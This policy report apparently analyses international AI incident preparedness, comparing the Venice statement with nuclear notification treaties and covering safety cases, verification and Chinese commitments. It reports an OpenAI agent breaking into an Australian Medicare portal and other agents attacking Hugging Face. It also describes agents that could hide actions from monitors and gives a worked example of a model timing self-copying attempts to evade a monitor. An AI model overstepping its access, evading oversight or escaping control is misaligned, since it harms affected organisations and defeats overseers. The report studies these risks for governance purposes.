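The signatories kept the Beijing plan's main penalty, loss of trade, and suggested "conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards". This might persuade countries whose AI companies depend on exports, but the United States and China would have little power to pressure each other this way. American companies already offer few frontier AI services in China, and Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to download, so there are no sales of those models to block.

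Smaller countries can also attach conditions to activities other than sales, such as training. In October 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

On a close reading, though, the penalty applies to the verification methods with which the international body would enforce the rules on proof of safety, not to the emergency measures. Nothing in the text rewards a state for reporting an incident promptly or punishes it for hiding one. This is a serious gap, because reporting can bring embarrassment, lawsuits and closer regulation. The Future Society's experts warned that punishment encourages companies to conceal incidents, that compulsory reports may contain little beyond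 what the law demands, and that voluntary schemes miss serious cases. A partial answer is to protect those who report in time, perhaps including an understanding between states that prompt notice of an accident is not an admission of hostile intent.

The signatories also asked states to "carve out" AI safety as a field in which their researchers cooperate, despite their rivalry over AI capabilities. The request concerns research and would not require either side to stop competing. Chinese and American scientists could develop tests together while their governments kept export controls and guarded their most advanced work.

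Some subjects would be easy to separate in this way, such as a common form for incident reports, but others would be hard. A good test of whether a model can attack a power grid is also useful to someone training a model to do it. A rival could learn from an honest incident report what a system did and how well its developer controls it. To make the separation work, the two sides would need a list of what they may share, and the statement does not include one.

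### What the nuclear conventions settle

Governments answered comparable questions about nuclear power in 1986. Five months after the Chornobyl disaster, they adopted one convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance. In its *International framework*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes the two treaties as the legal basis for emergency preparedness. The notification treaty, reproduced in full in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), is much more specific than the Venice text.

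| Question | Notification convention, 1986 | Venice statement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice? | An actual or likely radioactive release that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety | "Severe AI incidents", with no definition |
| Who must tell whom? | The state with jurisdiction over the facility tells the states at risk and the IAEA | Not specified |
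| How fast? | "Forthwith", with further data "promptly" | No deadline |
| What must the notice contain? | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, likely course and the protective measures taken | Not specified |
| Who receives it? | Named contact points in each state and at the IAEA, available continuously | An international body without a name or a parent organisation |
| What about military systems? | Covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located"; reporting of accidents outside its list is voluntary | No rule for secret or military systems |

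The convention requires states to give notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, relying more on procedure. States tell each other in advance whom to contact, and the IAEA keeps the list up to date. A state must report the data it has without waiting to finish its investigation, then supplement them at appropriate intervals.

AI negotiators could copy the compromise on military systems. The duty to notify applies to military reactors, but the list of covered activities does not mention nuclear weapons, so reporting a weapons accident is optional. An AI agreement might likewise require states to report any incident that spreads into civilian networks abroad, but let them decide whether to report incidents inside military systems. This would omit some of the most dangerous cases, but more states would probably sign.

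Enforcement is weak even in the nuclear case. States may take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of either procedure when it joins. Much of the system's value comes from routine cooperation. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Cooperation on Nuclear Emergency Preparedness*, the national authorities meet every two years, and one meeting drew 268 participants from 113 countries and seven international organisations. Experts from China and the United States sat on the same panel there. The agency also runs an information exchange, a network for assistance and large joint exercises. The international body that the Venice signatories proposed could do much of this without any power to punish.

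The comparison fails on detection, however. Radiation spreads through the air, and other countries can measure it. Swedish instruments picked up fallout from Chornobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident, so a state that hides a large release has a fair chance of being caught. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer may leave traces that nobody recognises, and a model that deceives its evaluators inside a laboratory leaves nothing for a foreign government to measure.

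It is also harder to tell when an AI incident has become serious. Experts can estimate how much radioactive material has escaped and where the wind will take it. They have no comparable measure for a model that has learned to evade its controls but has not yet hurt anyone. The convention also depends on states knowing what happens at their reactors. A government cannot notify anyone of an AI incident that the developer has not noticed or has chosen not to report.

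The politics also differed. The nuclear conventions followed a disaster that had already crossed borders, and the notification treaty came into force on 27 October 1986, a month after its adoption, according to the IAEA. The Venice signatories wanted governments to act before a comparable AI disaster, without the pressure it would create.

### The Medicare portal: 84 days

A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is a test case for the Venice measures. An internal OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent made the server run instructions sent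 through its public interface. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords.

| Stage | Time | Venice measure most relevant to the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breach on 18 June to OpenAI's internal record, by 12 August | 55 days | A tripwire on what agents do |
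| Internal record to email on 10 September | 29 days | Incident reporting with a deadline |
| Email to first reading by the Australian agency | Almost 36 hours | A contingency plan with a staffed contact point |
| Email to the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 9 days | A contingency plan that says whom to tell |

Counting by calendar date, 84 days passed between the breach and the email. The elapsed time was just under 83 days, because it was already 19 June in Australia when the agent entered the portal.

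A reporting duty could have shortened only the 29 days during which OpenAI knew about the breach. Under a three-day deadline, the company's notice would have arrived by about 15 August, 58 days after the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation and provide a detailed account. It later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The nuclear convention addresses this problem by requiring a state to give early notice with whatever facts it has.

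A deadline would not guarantee speed, however. Services Australia, which runs the portal, has been slow to report data breaches to the national privacy regulator. Auditors found that it sent 117 of its 165 notifications 50 or more days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. The agency had often missed the 30-day legal limit for assessing such breaches.

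The Medicare breach also probably would not have counted as a severe incident. The EU's AI Act reserves the term "serious incident" for events that cause major harm, such as death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or violations of fundamental rights. The breach fits much better into a separate category used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the "AI hazard", which covers circumstances that could plausibly lead to harm. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the hack as minor but also called the situation "obviously unacceptable". Both judgements are reasonable, because the agent did little apparent damage but its behaviour was an important warning. A reporting duty limited to actual damage would not have covered it.

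The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. The company found it during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it had begun after other OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. A reporting deadline cannot start until somebody notices the event. A tripwire might have saved most of these 55 days if it had worked while the agent was active and responded to conduct, such as an attempt to run commands on an outside server. A tripwire based on capability tests before release would probably not have helped.

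The Venice text is weak on this point because its detailed monitoring proposals cover systems after deployment, whereas this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards. OpenAI has since introduced something close to the necessary tripwire. According to Xinhua, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian parliamentary inquiry that staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to.

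Registration and disclosure would not have shortened the interval. The American authorities might have learned from them that the model existed, but not that it had entered a server in Australia. Australia's own monitoring also missed the breach, and Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

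A contingency plan would have helped after the email arrived. OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Bot Mutiny reports that Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, twelve days after OpenAI's email had offered a briefing. A contact point of the kind that the nuclear convention requires would have been much faster. Routing the report through the American government and an international body might not have been faster, since each extra recipient can add a delay. For incidents like this one, the developer should probably notify the affected organisation and both governments at the same time.

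The Australian government could have learned of the incident within days if there had been a live tripwire, a short reporting deadline and a staffed contact point. With incident reporting alone, it would still have waited about eight weeks.

### Vagueness, timing and rivals

Futurism, a technology news site, wrote that the Venice statement was "relatively vague on what these exact risks are" and noted that the signatories had not said whether the new bodies would be part of an organisation such as the United Nations. Vagueness about the risks matters fairly little for contact points and emergency powers, which governments would need in many different emergencies. It matters much more for tripwires, because an evaluator has to look for a particular result or action, and the Beijing red lines do not define these precisely enough.

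Others think such preparation is premature. At the London session in December 2025, some experts preferred to build capacity in response to actual incidents. They warned that precautionary duties could be burdensome, speculative and hard to defend politically. Others replied that some harms are irreversible and spread too quickly for governments to learn as they go. The Future Society adds that trained staff and working relationships take years to develop.

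The events of 2026 have strengthened the case for preparing early. The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach were not catastrophes, so they do not prove the worst predictions right, but governments can no longer say that there is nothing to report. The argument that it is too early to act still has some force against imposing heavy duties on every developer, but very little against keeping a list of contacts and holding a yearly exercise.

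The objection that rivals could not enforce such an agreement is harder to answer. Nobody can compel the United States or China to report an incident, and a government might keep quiet to protect a secret or avoid humiliation. Noema, whose parent organisation, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting, responds with the example of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides met during the Cold War. The magazine credits the conferences with helping to achieve several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The example shows that scientists can help enemies reach agreements, but not that states will admit their accidents.

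A better reply is that governments have a self-interested reason to disclose incidents, at least those that cross a border. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials might well take it for an American intelligence operation. Washington would then have good reason to explain the accident quickly, as would Beijing if the positions were reversed. This does not apply to an incident that stays inside a laboratory, because the state loses nothing by keeping quiet about it. Self-interest also would not make a tripwire reliable, because a government that ordered a pause could not know whether its rival would do the same. The signatories hoped that research on verification would eventually solve this problem.

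### Preparedness work in 2025 and 2026

International work since Venice has dealt more with reporting AI incidents than with responding to them. The OECD has produced a common reporting framework, but states and organisations still use different definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near misses and unverified claims. California's frontier AI law uses the term "critical safety incidents" for cases where a model causes or enables severe harm, for example by evading its developer's control. A company could therefore have to report an event in one place and not in another.

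The experts at the London session came from 12 countries and included staff of the OECD, national safety institutes and frontier AI companies. Their recommendations were more graduated than the Venice proposal, with compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary ones for near misses. The Future Society does not present these recommendations as a consensus. Most of the experts wanted common practices across borders, but others doubted that states with different institutions and attitudes to risk would accept them. One suggested compromise was to make national systems compatible without making them identical.

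The closest match to the body proposed in Venice may be the network of national AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It already connects many of the right experts, but The Future Society was still recommending that it help develop incident-reporting standards and common response protocols, and the institutes generally cannot give orders to companies. The United Nations has a broader membership. *Thematic discussion 3* at its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 covered safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the UN's disaster risk reduction office was one of the facilitators. Such a dialogue can spread ideas, but it does not run an emergency service. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is closer to an emergency service, though it connects only two states.

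Australia has gone further at the national level. On 10 November 2026 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the Medicare breach. He promised compulsory reporting and a regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently their own decision.

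The published recommendations are more cautious than the prime minister's promise. They ask officials to consider time-bound reporting but set neither a rule nor a start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties, but the length of the reporting period was still unclear in November, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

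## 2024 to 2026: proof of safety from developers, and the record of the signatories' companies

Besides emergency plans, the Venice signatories proposed a Safety Assurance Framework to make emergencies rarer. Frontier developers would have to prove to their own governments that a system will not cross red lines such as those in the Beijing statement. Several Chinese AI companies have had staff among the IDAIS signatories, and what those companies have promised and done since is some evidence of how much the signatures meant.

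### From early warning to release

The framework starts with early-warning thresholds. In the text IDAIS published, a model below the threshold needs "only limited testing and evaluation". If a model exceeds it, the developer must submit a high-confidence safety case, which the signatories define as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. For sufficiently advanced systems, the case should also cover the company's incentives and lines of accountability. For example, a company that paid its engineers a bonus for early release would have to explain why the bonus did not distort their tests. The signatories also suggested giving AI engineers a personal duty to protect the public interest, like the duties of doctors and lawyers.

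Before release, independent auditors would have enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to verify its tests. The signatories wrote that states "should" require these audits, but only that states "could" require independent experts to approve a safety case. A government could therefore adopt most of the framework and still leave the final decision to the developer.

The statement is also a little unclear about when developers must prove safety. Its summary requires a safety case before deployment, but a later passage mentions approval before "further training or deployment". The difference matters because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's internal agents did in 2026.

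After release, monitoring could include continuous automated checks of the model's behaviour, a central database of incidents, and reports when someone builds the model into a critical system. Software would also check that the safety case's assumptions still held, and safely shut the model down if someone used it in conditions the case did not cover.

Little of this was new in September 2024. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers in such industries keep revising a safety case until they retire the system. Leading AI companies already had voluntary safety policies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that these policies cover a company's general approach to risk, while a safety case assesses one system. Typically the developer writes the case, a third party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision. The Venice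 signatories wanted to make this a legal duty and connect it to the red lines.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is training a model for long programming tasks, and its government has set an early-warning threshold for self-replication. A model exceeds the threshold if it can complete, without human help, half of the steps needed to copy itself to an outside server. The figures that follow are invented.

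Early versions of the model complete a tenth of the steps, so the company runs routine tests and continues training. Halfway through training, a new version completes six tenths. This exceeds the threshold but does not cross the red line, because the model cannot yet produce a working copy. If the government requires approval before further training, the company must stop and write a safety case.

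*Safety Cases* (2024) describes how a developer might do this. The developer divides the system into parts small enough to analyse, such as an agent together with a classifier that monitors its outputs. For each part, the developer looks for ways it could cause an unacceptable outcome by itself and argues that the probability is acceptably low. The developer then does the same for interactions between the parts.

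Here the unacceptable outcome is a copy of the model running outside the company's control. The company's tests suggest that the agent tries to copy itself in one of every 10,000 tasks, and that the monitor misses one in 100 of these attempts. If these failures are independent, the agent makes one unnoticed attempt per million tasks. At 100,000 tasks a day, that is one every ten days, which the experts would surely reject. The company therefore cuts the model off from the internet and argues that this would stop 999 of every 1,000 unnoticed attempts. The estimate is now one escape per billion tasks, or about one every 27 years.

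The auditors should spend most of their time on the word "independent". If the agent has learned when it is not being monitored, it will make its attempts then, and the monitor may miss all of them. In that case, the estimate rises to one escape every 100 days. Such a flaw is realistic. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported in October 2026 that agents could have used a weakness in OpenAI's internal system to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

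If the experts accept a revised case, the company can finish training. It must then test the model again, since further training may have changed its abilities, and update the case before release. If the company releases the model only for closed networks and a customer later connects it to the internet, the run-time check should detect the failed assumption and shut the model down. But this safeguard depends on the company running the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove the check, which is a serious limitation for China's many open models.

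### Why the signatories wanted numbers

The signatories believed that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Simple statistics support this view. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. Evaluators would therefore need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, and about three billion to show that it fails less than once in a billion. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model must not behave better because it recognises them.

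*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) makes the same point about risky computer systems in general. It argues that testing alone is not enough when people need very high confidence, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand how the system works inside. An engineer who understands a machine can calculate how often it will fail from the known properties of its parts, without waiting for billions of trials.

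This is also the main objection to the Venice demand, as it was to the burden of proof in the Beijing statement, because nobody understands how a frontier model works inside that well. In the worked example, the first two figures came from tests and the third was the company's own judgement about its network. Multiplying the three gave a very small number, but one wrong assumption made it about 100 times too low.

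The signatories partly conceded the point by writing that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. A regulator that did not want to halt frontier development could accept safety cases that mix measurements with expert judgement, though this is a lower standard than the signatories asked for. It seems more practical for now, and even for an imperfect case, a company has to write down assumptions that auditors can challenge.

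It is also unclear how anyone would know that a case had convinced "the scientific community". AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a system is to escape human control. If a government used a panel of experts, the choice of members would largely decide the result.

### OpenAI and safety cases in 2026

By late 2026 at least one leading developer, OpenAI, had begun to use safety cases. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company would prepare a structured safety argument before a frontier training run. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and each could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged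 a high-priority safety alert in time.

Despite the veto, OpenAI did not quite commit to full safety cases. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes OpenAI as writing that such documents would "ideally" rise to the level of safety cases. The company described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it was hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines also do not cover the use of models inside the company or by the public. Thezvi praised the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

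OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models that month, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, two days after publishing the guidelines, and it is unclear whether the company had completed a safety case by then. In November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review to advance to each new stage. An internal advisory group may examine these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, whereas the Venice signatories wanted reviewers from outside the company.

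OpenAI's security rules come closer to the Venice idea of early warning. In August 2026 OpenAI said it required its strictest safeguards for work on its Astra models because it had determined that they "may have" a critical level of cyber capability. It kept a significant number of these projects paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that the models had the capability, as a company should under an early-warning threshold.

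The disagreement with the Venice signatories is mainly about the role of governments. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed compulsory evaluations of the most capable models by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, but CAISI could not approve or block a release, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In September the company proposed international technical standards and said they were not a system of licensing, compulsory checks before release or model approval, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom in *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

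By December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had gone further and proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. Their proposal is close to the Venice rule, but they left open how to enforce it and what role governments might have. They suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without exceeding a threshold based on perplexity alone.

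### Why states would need verification

If only one country enforced safety cases, it would slow its own companies and let its rival's catch up. Each government would therefore want to know that the other was enforcing them too, but a government can send inspectors only to companies within its own borders.

The Venice signatories therefore proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. At first, the new methods would let a state check a developer's test results and confirm that the safeguards in its safety case were in place. Later, they might let it check another state's declarations of large training runs. The signatories wanted independent research, and their summary names governments and philanthropists as the funders. The detailed section adds corporations but does not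 explain how the research would stay independent of the companies it was meant to check.

Audits are the most familiar method in the statement. An auditor can question staff and notice problems that automatic records would not show. But a government would hesitate to let foreign auditors into a laboratory whose models its armed forces might use. The signatories therefore wanted privacy-preserving methods that let an inspector confirm a claim without seeing the secrets behind it. For example, both sides might agree on a test and run it on a sealed computer that revealed only whether the model had passed.

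Software can keep an audit trail, a record of what a developer trained and tested and when. Inspectors need to know that nobody has altered it. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tamper-proof storage, such as write-once storage, for the records of what its agents do. This protects existing records but cannot show that they are complete.

If AI chips logged how much calculation they had done, inspectors could compare the total with the training runs that a state had declared, and a large difference would suggest a secret run. But Chinese and American officials would each have good reason to suspect monitoring hardware from the other country. The signatories wanted international teams to develop the monitoring methods together and try to defeat them, which is probably the only way to convince both sides.

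They also pointed out that trusted verification had made international agreements possible before, despite political tension. But AI models are harder for inspectors to count than missiles, because a developer can copy a model onto a few disks and hide it.

Verification is difficult even when no foreign rival is involved. METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's repairs when they published their findings in October. According to InfoCom, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published perplexity scores either, because they come from the company's internal code. Regulators could use better verification methods at home well before two governments relied on them in a treaty.

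### The companies' promises

People from Zhipu AI, ByteDance, StepFun and RealAI have signed IDAIS statements. They signed as individuals, so the companies' own promises are better evidence of corporate policy.

Zhipu made the strongest promise when it accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing red lines. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 organisations, and Zhipu was the only Chinese one. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025.

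It is unclear whether Zhipu kept its promise to publish a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published policies, fewer than the companies that signed in Seoul, so a signature alone does not show that a company followed through.

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance issued its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*. Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who later became IDAIS signatories, chair groups in the alliance. The document names 17 companies as the first to sign, including Zhipu and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. StepFun and RealAI were not among them, nor among the five more companies that had joined by July 2025, when StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai statement.

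| Question | Venice framework | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers stricter checks? | Early-warning thresholds tied to common red lines | Thresholds that each company sets, with government input where appropriate | No common trigger; companies define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| What must the developer show? | A quantitative safety case | That the remaining risk stays below the threshold | Clear information about a model's abilities, limits and risks; expert attack tests before release |
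| Who checks? | Independent auditors, and possibly experts with power to approve | The company, with outside evaluators as appropriate | "All stakeholders", with no particular body named |
| When must a company stop? | When it lacks approval, if the state requires it | When it cannot keep the risk below the threshold | No such duty |

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones because the two were so similar, with identical wording in places. The main difference he found was that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and what to do when a model crosses them, whereas the Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. If so,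 Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance had personally endorsed a stricter rule in Beijing than their companies accepted nine months later under the Chinese scheme. Zhipu, however, was still bound by its promise in Seoul.

The Chinese commitments may nevertheless matter more than an ordinary voluntary pledge. CAICT announced them, and the industry ministry guides the alliance. Singer points out that recommendations and an industry pledge from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 later became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies may sign partly because they expect something similar to become law.

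The alliance's July 2025 revision added a duty to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and to strengthen the assessment of misuse in high-risk situations. It also removed a reference to AI agents, whose "uncontrollable elements" companies were to study under the first version. A new website summarised 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments. Concordia AI judged these summaries "relatively generic", with no detailed insight into individual companies' practices.

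The largest gap in the record is evidence of whether companies kept their promises. To check, outsiders would need to know which dangerous abilities each company tested for before releasing a model, who ran the tests and what the company did about bad results. It is unclear how much of this information any of the four companies has published with its models. There is therefore fair evidence that Zhipu and ByteDance made promises, but much less about whether they kept them. Neither scheme includes a company-level promise from StepFun or RealAI.

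### Shanghai's Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a non-governmental organisation, released version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the closest Chinese counterpart to the Venice thresholds. Both organisations have ties to the dialogues. The framework is a guide for developers of general-purpose models and covers identifying risks, setting thresholds, testing models, reducing dangers and assigning responsibility within the company. It sets early-warning indicators and red lines for each kind of risk, so developers get a warning before a model becomes unacceptable.

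The framework covers seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. It includes counterparts to most of the Beijing red lines and adds manipulation and collusion. Power seeking has no category of its own, and the weapons category does not mention nuclear weapons.

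Unlike the industry commitments, the framework quickly led to published tests. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analysed each risk by where people use a model, who or what might cause the harm, and which ability would make it possible. The researchers tested 18 leading models against the framework's early-warning indicators and red lines. An updated technical report with the same title (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reached version 1.5 on 15 February 2026. It covers five areas of risk and adds measures to reduce them. Lu Chaochao, who signed the Shanghai statement, and the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, are among its authors.

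This is the best evidence that people around the dialogues have turned the idea of early warning into practical work, though the idea predates the Venice meeting. In May 2024, four months before that meeting, Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told ministers in Seoul that countries should test for early-warning indicators and agree on responses in advance. He cited the Beijing red lines as one inspiration. In July 2024, Zhou proposed yellow and red lines for AI.

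The framework is also voluntary, and its tests provide much less evidence than the Venice signatories wanted from a safety case. A survey of many models can show which may be approaching a red line, but it cannot establish that a particular company's safeguards will work, which would require access to the company's staff, systems and records. It is unclear whether Zhipu, ByteDance, StepFun or RealAI has adopted the framework or given outside auditors such access.

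## July 2023 to June 2025: what Chinese officials said about AI emergencies

Chinese officials were already calling for AI warning and response mechanisms before the first IDAIS meeting. Over the next two years they raised the subject again, in increasingly specific language, at the United Nations, at international conferences and in Communist Party documents. None of these statements created a legal duty to report AI incidents, and China's binding AI rules dealt mostly with other matters. The generative AI regulation of July 2023, for example, requires companies to assess the safety of their services, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes these assessments as primarily a way to prevent politically sensitive content.

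### Zhang Jun at the Security Council

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the international community needed to "establish effective risk warning and response mechanisms" (English wording from China Daily, 2023). The Chinese meeting record has the original phrase, 建立有效的风险预警和应对机制 (UN Security Council, *第九三八一次会议*, 2023). Zhang wanted to prevent risks beyond human control and machines that kill people autonomously. He also called for testing throughout an AI system's life, so that people could press a "stop button" (停止键) at critical moments. He asked leading technology companies to avoid developing or using technology that might have serious negative consequences.

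The stop button resembles the shutdown that the Ditchley signatories demanded three months later, but Zhang did not say who should be able to press it, who would issue warnings, or what a country that received one would have to do. He wanted each country to be free to govern AI in a way that suited its own conditions, and he criticised unnamed developed countries for obstructing the technological development of others. His speech put China's position on record but did not commit the government to any particular action.

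António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had raised the subject before Zhang that morning, saying that the world should build the capacity to monitor future AI risks and respond to them. He also welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired by organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Zeng Yi, who would sign the first IDAIS statement that October, also spoke before Zhang, warning that AI could cause human extinction and proposing that the Council set up a working group on AI for peace and security. Zhang thanked Zeng and the other expert speaker, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, for their insights. Delegates from Ghana, Japan and Mozambique also mentioned early warning, but they meant using AI to predict armed conflicts, not detecting dangers from AI.

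### The Global AI Governance Initiative and Bletchley

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The full text appeared two days later, eleven days before the first IDAIS statement. It proposes to test and assess AI according to levels of risk, with "rapid and effective response", and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The first phrase is 快速有效响应 in the Chinese text, 中国网信网's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023). It comes at the end of a list about flexible regulation with different rules for different levels of risk, so it may only mean that regulators should keep up with the technology, rather than plan for emergencies.

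The Initiative also supports UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI, which would coordinate on major issues of AI development, security and governance. This institution is the closest official counterpart to the international body that the Venice signatories proposed eleven months later, but the text gives it no particular role in an emergency.

Other passages in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) would be hard to reconcile with the IDAIS proposals. The English text calls for full respect for differences in national policies and practices, and opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that create barriers to AI development. Chinese diplomats could perhaps accept the Beijing statement's trade penalty if all countries had agreed to it, since it would no longer be unilateral. The international audit of China's own rules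 would be harder to reconcile with the Initiative. However, the Initiative is a diplomatic proposal and doesn't legally bind China or any other state.

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British summit. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes the aim as AI that is safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". In a passage that Singer and colleagues quote, the signatory governments also recognised that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. China was endorsing a statement specifically about frontier AI, and doing so outside the UN, where it usually prefers to discuss such matters. The declaration is a political statement rather than a treaty, and it does not require a government that learns of a dangerous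 model to tell others.

### 2024: party policy and technical guidance

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee, adopted a decision on economic and social policy for the next five years. One of its goals was 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which Singer and colleagues translate as "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Such a decision is one of the party's most authoritative types of document. It sets priorities for ministries and legislators, so it has much more practical weight in China than a speech at the UN, though it is not a law and does not bind companies as a regulation does.

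It was less clear which risks the party had in mind. The decision placed the goal among major public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but the official explainer mentioned risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. In a later article in the party newspaper, People's Daily, a senior official from Jiangsu province called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on the controllability of general-purpose models. Ministries could therefore have read the goal as covering catastrophic risks, but could also have carried it out without addressing them.

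TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, the day after the Venice meeting ended. The framework lists risks that include future AI systems acquiring resources, copying themselves and trying to take control from people. It also recommends a mechanism for responding to AI safety incidents, with emergency plans and drills. This was much closer to emergency preparedness than anything in the Third Plenum decision, but the framework had less authority. It is technical guidance that companies may ignore unless regulators turn parts of it into compulsory rules.

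In November Xi made a narrower commitment. He and the American president, Joe Biden, agreed at a meeting that AI should not control nuclear weapons, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). This is a red line in the ordinary sense, but it is a political understanding rather than a treaty, and it covers only one military use of AI.

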